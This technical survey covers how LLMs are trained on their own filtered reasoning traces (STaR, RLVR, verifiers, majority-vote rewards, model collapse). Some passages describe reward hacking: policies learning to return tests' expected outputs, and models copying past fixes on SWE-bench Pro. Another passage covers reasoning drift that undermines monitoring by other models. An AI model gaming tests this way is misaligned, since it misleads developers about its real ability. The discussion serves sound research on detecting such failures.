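| 400 | 50% | 1,600 | 800 | 375 |
| 400 | 10% | 1,600 | 160 | 138 |
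| 200 | 0% | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The program keeps 960 traces, and 83% of them come from the easiest 400 problems. About half of the problems contribute nothing.

The imbalance can persist for many rounds. Koh and colleagues found that, over ten rounds on a set of science questions, STaR used some hard problems once or twice and some easy ones 10 to 13 times. On average across six datasets, 72% of the problems in the least-used quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later. For the most-used quarter, the figure was 91%.

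### Getting more from the hard problems

The simplest remedy is a quota on the number of traces kept per problem. If the program keeps at most one, the easy group supplies 375 traces and the hard group 138, so the easy share falls from 83% to 73%. The quota only removes easy traces and can't create hard ones.

With 16 attempts each instead of four, about 326 of the 400 hard problems would yield at least one correct trace, and with the quota, the share of traces from easy problems would fall to 53%. This would take 4,800 extra attempts and wouldn't produce correct traces for the 200 problems the model never solves. It also relies on correct answers to hard problems coming from correct reasoning, which is less likely than for easy ones. If those 200 problems were yes-or-no questions and the model guessed, the filter would accept about 400 worthless traces.

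In Koh and colleagues' experiments, more attempts per problem didn't reliably improve scores. A version with five attempts and no hints scored lower on four of six datasets than a similar version with two attempts, the second with a hint. Those versions differ in both the number of attempts and the use of hints, but ReST-EM, with 11 attempts and a quota, also scored lower on four of six datasets than the version of STaR that continues training from the latest model.

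Of these remedies, only hints can produce a trace for a problem the model never solves. They helped on CommonsenseQA, but Koh and colleagues turned them off for mathematics because they noticeably lowered accuracy. A model given the answer to a word problem can write a trace that ends in the right number without finding the steps that lead to it.

AdaSTaR, a method from Koh and colleagues, changes which problems the model attempts. It prioritises the problems that have gone longest without an attempt, and breaks ties in favour of those with the lowest recent success rate. Sampling stops once the round has enough correct traces.

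On its own, this rule pushes a weak model towards problems it can't yet handle. In samples of accepted traces graded by GPT-4o, the rule produced 9% more flawed reasoning behind correct answers than ordinary sampling did. AdaSTaR therefore adds a curriculum, an ordering that starts with easier material. If the model attempted m problems in a round and has training accuracy α, AdaSTaR moves only the first mα² problems in the queue to the back. With 400 problems and 50% accuracy, it moves 100. The other 300 tend to be easier and stay near the front, so the model soon sees them again. At 90% accuracy, 324 problems move to the back and the curriculum has little effect.

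AdaSTaR matched or beat every baseline on all six datasets and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate baseline. Without the curriculum, its average accuracy fell from 77.8% to 68.3%, largely because its accuracy on CLadder dropped from 95.6% to 52.4%.

The base model still has to be good enough. None of the STaR variants improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, although they worked with Qwen 2.5 3B, a model of similar size. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in RLVR.

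Rejected traces can also be used for training. Yeom and colleagues fine-tuned a model to solve problems using its correct traces, and to answer "Is the answer correct?" using both correct and incorrect ones. Accuracy was similar to STaR's, but for Llama-3-3B the method cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.38 to 0.11.

### Training a verifier on the part with answers

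Developers can train a separate verifier on labelled traces, both right and wrong. V-STaR, another 2024 method, trains one on the solutions that STaR samples and uses it to choose among several answers to a new problem. Developers could also sample traces for problems without an answer key, keep the ones the verifier accepts, and fine-tune on them. In principle, they could then build a much larger dataset from a small verified subset.

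The unlabelled problems are often harder, however, which lowers the quality of the data even if the verifier stays equally good. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct traces and 10% of wrong ones. On problems that the model solves half the time, it accepts 45 correct traces and 5 wrong ones out of every 100, so 90% of the accepted data is correct. At a solve rate of 10%, it accepts 9 correct traces and 9 wrong ones, so half of the accepted data is wrong. At 1%, only about 8% of the accepted traces are correct. To keep the data 90% correct at that solve rate, the verifier could accept only about one in every thousand wrong traces.

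The verifier may also perform worse on unfamiliar material. Mahan, Phung and colleagues tested this for human preferences in *Generative Reward Models* (2024). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning and then pick the better of two responses, using a STaR-like loop that checks the choice against a human-aligned label. Before training, the model agreed with the labels 67.75% of the time on general requests.

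Fine-tuning only on the judgements that matched the labels left agreement at 67.4%. Training on pairs of matching and non-matching judgements, so that the model learned to favour the matching one, raised it to 73.9%. At least for a judge, most of the useful signal was in the non-matching judgements.

The trained judges beat untrained ones by 9–31% on data like their training data, but by only 2–6% on other data. Mahan and colleagues found that the trained judges still transferred much better than conventional reward models, which output only a number. These tests vary the kind of request, not its difficulty, and their labels record preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about whether training on easy problems carries over to hard ones. A fair test would train a verifier on easy problems, apply it to hard ones with hidden answers, and count how many of the traces it accepted were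 correct.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Rejection sampling trains a model only on text it can already produce, so it isn't obvious that the method can teach the model anything new. The same doubt applies to RLVR, and most of the experiments on this question have used RLVR.

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 roughly estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

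Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. The pattern also appeared in programming and visual reasoning. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

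A small example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 80% of the time and B 0.01% of the time. Average accuracy rises from about 10% to 40%. Over 256 attempts, both models almost certainly solve A, but the base model has a 92% chance of solving B, compared with 2.5% for the trained model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The base model could also solve almost every 2024 AIME problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's traces, though that check covered only two problems. With distillation, by contrast, the student outperformed its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested, presumably because a teacher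 can supply traces that the student wouldn't write itself.

Some of the base model's correct answers could have been lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would hit it about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's traces for the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The programming results supported the same conclusion, and unit tests are much harder to pass by guessing.

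Yang (2026) argues in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that many published crossings are weaker evidence than they look. A crossing requires a real lead at small k and a real deficit at large k, and the curves reuse the same samples at every k. Of nine public models tested at the usual response-length limits, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting a small deficit, so failing to confirm a crossing doesn't rule it out.

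Length limits can also create or hide a crossing. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model failed to finish 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version 12.2%, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. Yang then ran a cleaner comparison with a limit of 32,768 tokens, using 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with the main training set.

| Trained model | Change at k = 1 (points) | Change at k = 128 (points) | Crossing confirmed? |
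|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Some replies to Yue and colleagues had attributed the crossings to too little training. ProRL still crossed despite unusually long training, which counts against that explanation. But AceReason stayed ahead throughout, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

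On average, RLVR helped with hard problems. The deficit at large k came from the 2–3% of problems where the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang also trained models from the same base and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead. If a stronger model wrote the fine-tuning traces, this repeats Yue and colleagues' distillation result. If the model wrote its own traces, the result would favour the older method.

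Other 2026 results show both gains and losses. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on grade-school problems and found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still think that RLVR only brings out existing knowledge, partly because the model's internal signals of reasoning mistakes barely changed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests treating preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate aims, which an average accuracy score mixes together.

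Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual words behind the improvement from RLVR. On 120 AIME problems, RLVR raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write each response, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

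The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something else made a few choices for it. Sampling more heavily from the traces to which it already assigned high probability gave no consistent improvement on AIME, so this simple sharpening didn't reproduce everything the trained model's choices contributed. The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so most of the accuracy gain is possible with a smaller loss of variety.

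The best evidence for new abilities comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. When training used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These results support putting more effort into hard problems and suggest that repeated training on easy ones causes much of the narrowing.

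Whether those gains count as new abilities depends partly on how often a model must solve a problem before you say it can. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so the base model could probably have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems with more attempts. For someone using the model, a rise from one success in 1,000 to one in two is a new ability in practice, even if the base model could have written the same solution.

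## What happens when the check is incomplete or wrong?

An answer key can be perfectly accurate and still let bad reasoning through, because the program that uses it never reads the trace. Suppose 30% of a model's traces are sound and always reach the correct answer, while the other 70% end in a guess that is right with probability g. Among the traces that pass, the sound share is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7g).

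On two-choice questions, a guess succeeds half the time (g = 0.5), so 46% of the accepted traces are sound and the rest are lucky guesses. With four choices, 63% are sound. If a guess succeeds only 1% of the time, as it might when the answer is a number, 98% are sound.

Repeating the process increases the share of sound traces. If each new model reproduced the mix of traces in its training data, that share would rise on two-choice questions from 30% to 46%, 63% and 77% over three rounds, without anyone reading a trace. This works only because guesses fail more often than sound reasoning does. A bad method that happens to give the right answer on every training problem has g = 1, so more rounds will not remove it.

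### Traces that stop reading like language

An answer check also ignores the wording of the trace. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was an early example, and later models have produced odder ones. A trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 includes the line "Ear illusions", with nothing around it to explain what that means. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define this drift as

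LD(π) = E_x[ KL( P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ],

where P(·|x) is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for question x, π is the policy, and KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are.

When only the final answer earns reward, the expected reward depends on

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) π(y|x, z),

where y is the correct answer and z runs over all possible traces. Any trace will do, provided the right answer follows it. Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR therefore sets no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does, because it ties the model to a fixed set of examples. STaR writes a new set of examples in every round, so the proof doesn't limit drift over many rounds of bootstrapping.

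Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This result depends largely on how they define drift, so it doesn't prove that readable reasoning reduces accuracy. People sometimes give wrong answers, so P gives those answers some probability. A model that becomes certain of the right answer therefore gets a very high drift score, even if it writes perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that this still counts as drift.

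The experimental evidence on the cost is mixed. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made its traces easier to read but hurt its performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency repaired it at no cost in accuracy. (Keeping to one language is only part of being readable, of course.)

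To measure drift in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, by fine-tuning on worked solutions, with five runs of each. They then cut off every trace at ten points and had three other small models predict its final answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, these models predicted the answer less well from the RLVR traces than from the fine-tuned ones, even when the checkpoints had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

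Sullivan and Koller think that drift appears when the model has to discover new behaviour. Their results fit this explanation, since Qwen could already solve many of the problems, while Llama and Gemma nearly tripled their accuracy. But the pattern comes from only three models and one dataset. The comparison is also with models that had just been trained to imitate human solutions, so it doesn't show how far RLVR moved the language from the base model's.

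Separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at reading each other's traces than separate fine-tuned runs were. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to monitor a model's reasoning with another model trained the same way.

### Good work marked wrong, and bad work marked right

Answer checks often mark answers incorrectly, unlike in the examples so far. *Tulu 3*'s strict answer matching rejected correct answers that were in the wrong format. Sullivan and Koller's base models had a similar problem. After answering, they went on to invent and solve further questions, and the program marked only the last answer it found. The Qwen base model scored 20% under this check, but another 41% of its responses gave the correct answer first and then carried on. RLVR raised the score to 79%, and about two-thirds of that gain came from learning to stop after answering.

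Software tests can also reject working solutions. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, a model gets a problem report from an open-source project and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject working solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks outside the audit. The leading models could also reproduce the original human fix for some tasks, which suggests that they had seen it in training.

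OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. It adds that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

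If 30% of the public tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. It may have memorised the expected solution or guessed a detail that the task never mentions. On the broken tasks, whether a solution passes or fails has little to do with programming skill.

Both audits concern benchmarks, but a training set built the same way would have the same faults, and GRPO would train the model on the faulty rewards. Suppose four of eight rollouts fix a bug, but the hidden test requires a function name that the task never gives, and only one of those four happens to use it. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Training then makes the other three working fixes less likely, along with the four failures, and the model learns to guess names.

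Weak tests cause the opposite error. If the tests for a sorting function never include repeated numbers, they will accept a program that deletes duplicates. On a hard problem where every genuine attempt fails, a rollout that returns the tests' expected outputs without solving the problem would receive the +2.65. Training can then make this trick common, even if the policy almost never used it before.

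### Gains that a useless reward can also produce

Faulty rewards can still raise a model's benchmark score, which makes them harder to notice. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones by 29.1. The random and incorrect-answer rewards often failed to raise accuracy on Llama and OLMo models.

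A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the gain has to come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to the model's tendency to write code in its reasoning traces without running it. Responses with such code were more often correct, and training raised their share from 65% to over 90%, even with the useless rewards. GRPO's clipping may explain this increase, since it can favour outputs to which the model already assigns high probability.

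On this model and benchmark, training with a real answer key beat training with random rewards by less than 8 points. A substitute for an answer key may therefore contribute no information even if it raises a Qwen model's score by 20 points. A convincing test of a substitute would also include training with random rewards and experiments on other model families.

Experiments need a separate control for formatting. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on answers the models themselves had checked, and found that some of the gain in the first round came from putting answers in the required format.

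### How good is filtered data?

Suppose a generator is right with probability q, and a filter accepts correct outputs at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. The share of accepted data that is correct, known as the filter's precision, is

aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

For the hypothetical verifier described earlier, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 50% at a solve rate of 10% to 93% at a solve rate of 60%.

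The filter multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a/b, which is 9 here. Odds of 3 to 2 become 27 to 2, and odds of 1 to 9 become even. A much stricter filter that accepts 9% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones has the same precision but leaves a tenth as much data. An AI judge applying a rubric also has acceptance rates, though they are harder to measure.

### Model collapse and the breakdown point

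Whether half-correct data is useful for training depends on how models respond to its errors. The risk is model collapse, in which models lose quality because they train on generated data without adequate selection or fresh data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tests for collapse by checking whether the new model does worse than the model that generated its data.

Their theory covers a classifier that sorts points into two groups. A generator labels the points and gets a share p of them wrong. A filter keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, the same quantities as a and b above. The breakdown point is

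p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, a model trained on the accepted labels reaches 100% accuracy if p is below p*, and 0% if p is above it. The condition p < p* is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that more than half of the accepted labels are correct. p* is 0.5 without a filter and 1 with a perfect one. The filter in the last example has p* = 0.9, so the generator that is right 10% of the time is exactly at the threshold.

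Real training has less data and softer thresholds. In simulations with limited data, one weak filter worked best with about 10,000 accepted examples, and training on more made the model worse.

For a more realistic test, Feng and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Ordinary software can calculate them exactly, so the predictions are easy to check. After 200,000 training examples, the transformer's first answer was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. But the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that close only 19.2% of the time, so its probabilities didn't help identify the good candidates.

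Feng and colleagues then trained new transformers from scratch on the first one's answers. Without a filter, the new model was worse than the generator even with 10 million answers, 50 times the original training set. Keeping only answers within 1% of the truth nearly doubled accuracy. They also tried noisy filters that kept every good answer and some of the bad ones. The new model outperformed the generator once p* reached about 0.65, which means the filter let through roughly 54% of the bad answers.

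They see this as the transition the theory predicts, but the match is loose. A generator that is wrong about 80% of the time should need a p* above 0.80. At 0.65, only about a third of the accepted answers were within the tolerance, and the new model still improved. A model probably still learns something about an eigenvalue from a near miss, whereas a wrong label in a two-way choice is the opposite of the truth.

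In the language-model test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They scored each generated summary by how many individual words it shared with the human one. A model trained on a random eighth of the generated summaries did worse than the model that wrote them, but one trained on the highest-scoring eighth beat a model trained on all the human summaries.

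That filter needs a reference text for every article, but two others don't. In one, Llama-2 selected the summaries that were most predictable to it, and the resulting model beat the generator. In the other, a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected the summaries, and the result was about as good as random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself. So a model that writes better summaries isn't necessarily better at selecting them. The measured values of p* ranked the filters correctly, which is useful because a developer can estimate p* from a sample with references before paying for training.

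In the Llama-2 experiment, the generator had trained on an eighth of the articles and then chose from all of them. The new model therefore saw articles the generator had not trained on, so the result does not show a model improving itself from nothing. Feng and colleagues also suspect that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn.

### Where repeated retraining ends up

One round of filtering can help even if the filter is somewhat wrong. Over many rounds, the filter's mistakes matter more. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work this out for linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients θ* in y = xᵀθ* + noise. Their verifier has its own belief about the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a generated point (x, y) if

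|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where r sets how tolerant the verifier is and σ_c allows for noise. In each round, the current model generates points, the verifier filters them, and a new model learns only from those that pass.

Yi and colleagues prove that the model's expected squared distance from θ_c, the verifier's belief, shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from a noise term that vanishes as the number of accepted points grows. The final model therefore inherits any error in that belief, and a stricter verifier only changes how fast the model converges.

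The early rounds can be misleading. For example, a coefficient's true value might be 10 while the verifier treats 11 as correct, and the model might start at 8 and halve its distance from 11 each round.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error against the truth | Distance from the verifier's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 9.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
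| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| In the limit | 11.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A developer who stopped after two rounds would report a large improvement. By the fourth round, the model has lost about a third of that improvement, though it is still better than at the start. If the verifier used 13 as the value, the model would end up worse than it began.

Experiments on images and text fit the theory, with some caveats. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, improved to 21.17. A generator trained on 60,000 real images scored 17.56. But the verifier had learned from those same 60,000 images, and much of the improvement came from information in them. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined.

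They also retrained a small language model on news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only the summaries closest to human references. Scores rose at first, then levelled off. Without the filter, scores fluctuated around their starting level, so unfiltered retraining doesn't always cause collapse.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies how strict a verifier should be when it has access to the truth. The verifier accepts a generated answer if the answer's error is at most δ. When δ is small compared with the randomness in the generated answers, repeated rounds of full fine-tuning shrink the initial error geometrically.

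However, a stricter check can also make the model worse. It leaves fewer examples to train on, and if the model's answers vary little, the examples that pass are mostly ones it already gets right. When training updates only some of the parameters, the error can fall and then rise again as the check gets stricter. Adding some randomness to the answers can help, because it gives the verifier a wider range of answers to filter. STaR had a similar problem when its accepted traces came mostly from easy questions.

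Both analyses assume that true coefficients exist. Yi and colleagues note that language may have no single "true model". The lighthouse story has no θ*, so if the theory carries over, repeated filtering would move the model towards whatever the verifier rates highly. When the policy is its own verifier, its ratings of its own work can rise while its accuracy falls, a failure known as policy collapse.

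### The generation-verification gap

A model can usefully filter its own answers only if it recognises good ones more reliably than it produces them. Song and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Write u(x, y) for the true score of answer y to question x, and J(f) for the average true score of a generator f. A verifier g rates each answer, and a function w turns that rating into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the generator's answers gives a new distribution,

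f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(rating of y by g),

and the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

For a single right-or-wrong question, the gap is the filter's precision minus the generator's accuracy. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the gap is 33 points when the generator is right 60% of the time and 40 points when it is right 10% of the time. Dividing each gap by the generator's room for improvement gives relative gaps of 83% and 44%.

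Song and colleagues measured the gap by having each model score its own answers, 128 per question. When the model reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10, the relative gap on mathematics grew steadily with pre-training compute. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and even Llama-2 7B, mostly had no gap, although they could solve some of the problems. When the researchers paired different models, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, since better generators make subtler mistakes.

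Different ways of asking for a rating caught different errors. For Qwen-2 1.5B, one method gave a gap of 5.27 points and another gave 2.78, while keeping only the answers that passed both raised the gap to 7.68. This is an easy improvement, but still far from the 33 points in the made-up example.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. Song and colleagues tested models on trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset and on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, with these results for three Qwen-2 models.

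| Model | Trivia accuracy (%) | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

For trivia, all three gaps are under one point. Song and colleagues attribute this to models being unable to check facts they don't know. The two smaller models also couldn't reliably check their own Sudoku solutions, even though a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in.

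Even where a gap exists, it doesn't last. On grade-school problems, it fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training on self-selected answers, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models fail to recognise rare correct answers and converge on wrong ones.

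### Recognising facts without being able to recall them

The trivia result doesn't hold for every way of measuring verification. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate factual gaps from computational ones, such as sudoku, and aesthetic ones, where a model prefers writing that is better than its own. To study factual gaps, they invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

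GPT 5.4 shows the same pattern. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When someone proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. With q = 0.5, the precision formula implies that 87% of the accepted scores would be correct, an apparent gap of 37 points.

That estimate is probably too optimistic for self-training. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model's own mistakes are answers it finds plausible, so they should be harder for it to reject. The two studies also used very different models, and Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether a model could improve by choosing among its own answers. They found that more reasoning at answer time didn't close the gap.

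A model's checks can also fail when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Similarly, on questions about the weekly American music chart, frontier models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model with this weakness would let outdated answers into its training data even after it had stopped giving them itself.

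## Can a model's agreement with itself replace the answer key?

Without an answer key, a program can still compare a model's answers with one another. If 40 of 64 attempts at a problem end in the same number, that number is often a good guess at the answer. R1-Zero, for example, scored higher on AIME when only its most common answer to each problem counted. Several methods train the model on this guess as if it came from an answer key.

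### Votes and confidence

A majority-vote label is the most common answer among a model's own samples, even if fewer than half of them agree on it. For N rollouts y₁, …, y_N of question x, the reward is

r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) = argmax_a #{i : ans(yᵢ) = a}, and 0 otherwise,

where ans(y) is the final answer in rollout y. The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a 2025 method that trains a model on the questions of a test without their answers. In the set-up that Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) use in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 64 rollouts vote on each question and GRPO trains on 32 of them.

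The other family of rewards uses the model's confidence, which a program can calculate from the next-token probabilities in a single rollout. One version rewards low entropy:

r(x, y) = −(1/T) Σₜ H(πₜ),

where T is the number of tokens, πₜ is the next-token distribution at position t and H is its entropy. Another, self-certainty, rewards distance from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

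r(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ).

Voting depends on a model being right more often when its answers agree, and confidence rewards depend on it being right more often when it is confident.

### What three votes do

Suppose a model answers a two-choice question three times. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. With a 40% chance per answer, that probability falls to 35.2%.

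Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice, the correct answer wins 49.6% of three-sample votes, with ties broken at random, and almost every 64-sample vote. The right answer therefore has to be the model's most common answer, but it can appear in fewer than half of the samples.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives the average effect of training on such votes. For the two answers, A and B, training adjusts the log-odds of A, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of A. As z increases, the log-probability of A changes at rate 1 − p and that of B at rate −p. The simplest policy gradient multiplies each sample's rate by its reward and averages over the three samples.

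| Votes | Probability | Update to z |
|---|---|---|
| Three for A | p³ | 1 − p |
| Two for A, one for B | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) |
| One for A, two for B | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p |
| Three for B | (1 − p)³ | −p |

Multiplying each update by its probability and adding them up gives

p³(1 − p) + 2p²(1 − p)² − 2p²(1 − p)² − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

GRPO gives the same formula multiplied by √2, although its whole signal comes from the split votes, because unanimous groups contribute nothing.

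The sign of the average update depends only on whether p is above or below one half. The update is +0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4, so training pushes each question towards the answer the model already gives more often. If A is correct, an answer key would give an average update of p(1 − p), or +0.24 in both cases. Replacing the key with a vote multiplies that update by 2p − 1, which makes it a fifth as large in these examples and reverses it when the more common answer is wrong.

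*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for real rollouts. If the model's most common answer to a question never changes, repeated updates lead to the starting policy restricted to rollouts that end in that answer. This amounts to rejection sampling with the vote in place of the answer key.

When a model is trained to agree with itself, its accuracy tends to rise and then fall, and in the worst cases it ends up giving the same answer to every question. Training would be fairly safe, though limited, if it only made the model settle on what was already its most common answer to each question. Final accuracy would then equal the share of questions where that answer is right, and further training wouldn't lower it.

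### The rise and fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem, once using majority votes to assign rewards and once using the answer key. On three competition benchmarks, voting at first matched or beat the answer key. Continued training with voting led to policy collapse, in which the rollouts agreed with the vote more and more often while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell.

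They then tried five self-assigned rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Runs with more rollouts per problem collapsed sooner. Those with 32 collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer lasted a full pass. Extra rollouts make the label chosen by vote more reliable, but they also push the model harder towards its most common answer.

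Another reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so every extra token lowers it. Training with it made the model's answers too short. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly.

He et al. conclude that all of these methods eventually collapse and differ only in when. But in their own appendix, self-certainty stayed stable for every number of rollouts they tried. It also barely improved the model, so it may be stable because it changes the model so little. Their general argument that these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences doesn't fully cover self-certainty either.

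A short run to see when a model collapses could also help a developer choose which model to train. The collapse step is the first training step at which fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards match those an answer key would give. Across seven models, later collapse correlated with a larger gain from ordinary RLVR. With settings that speed up collapse, testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

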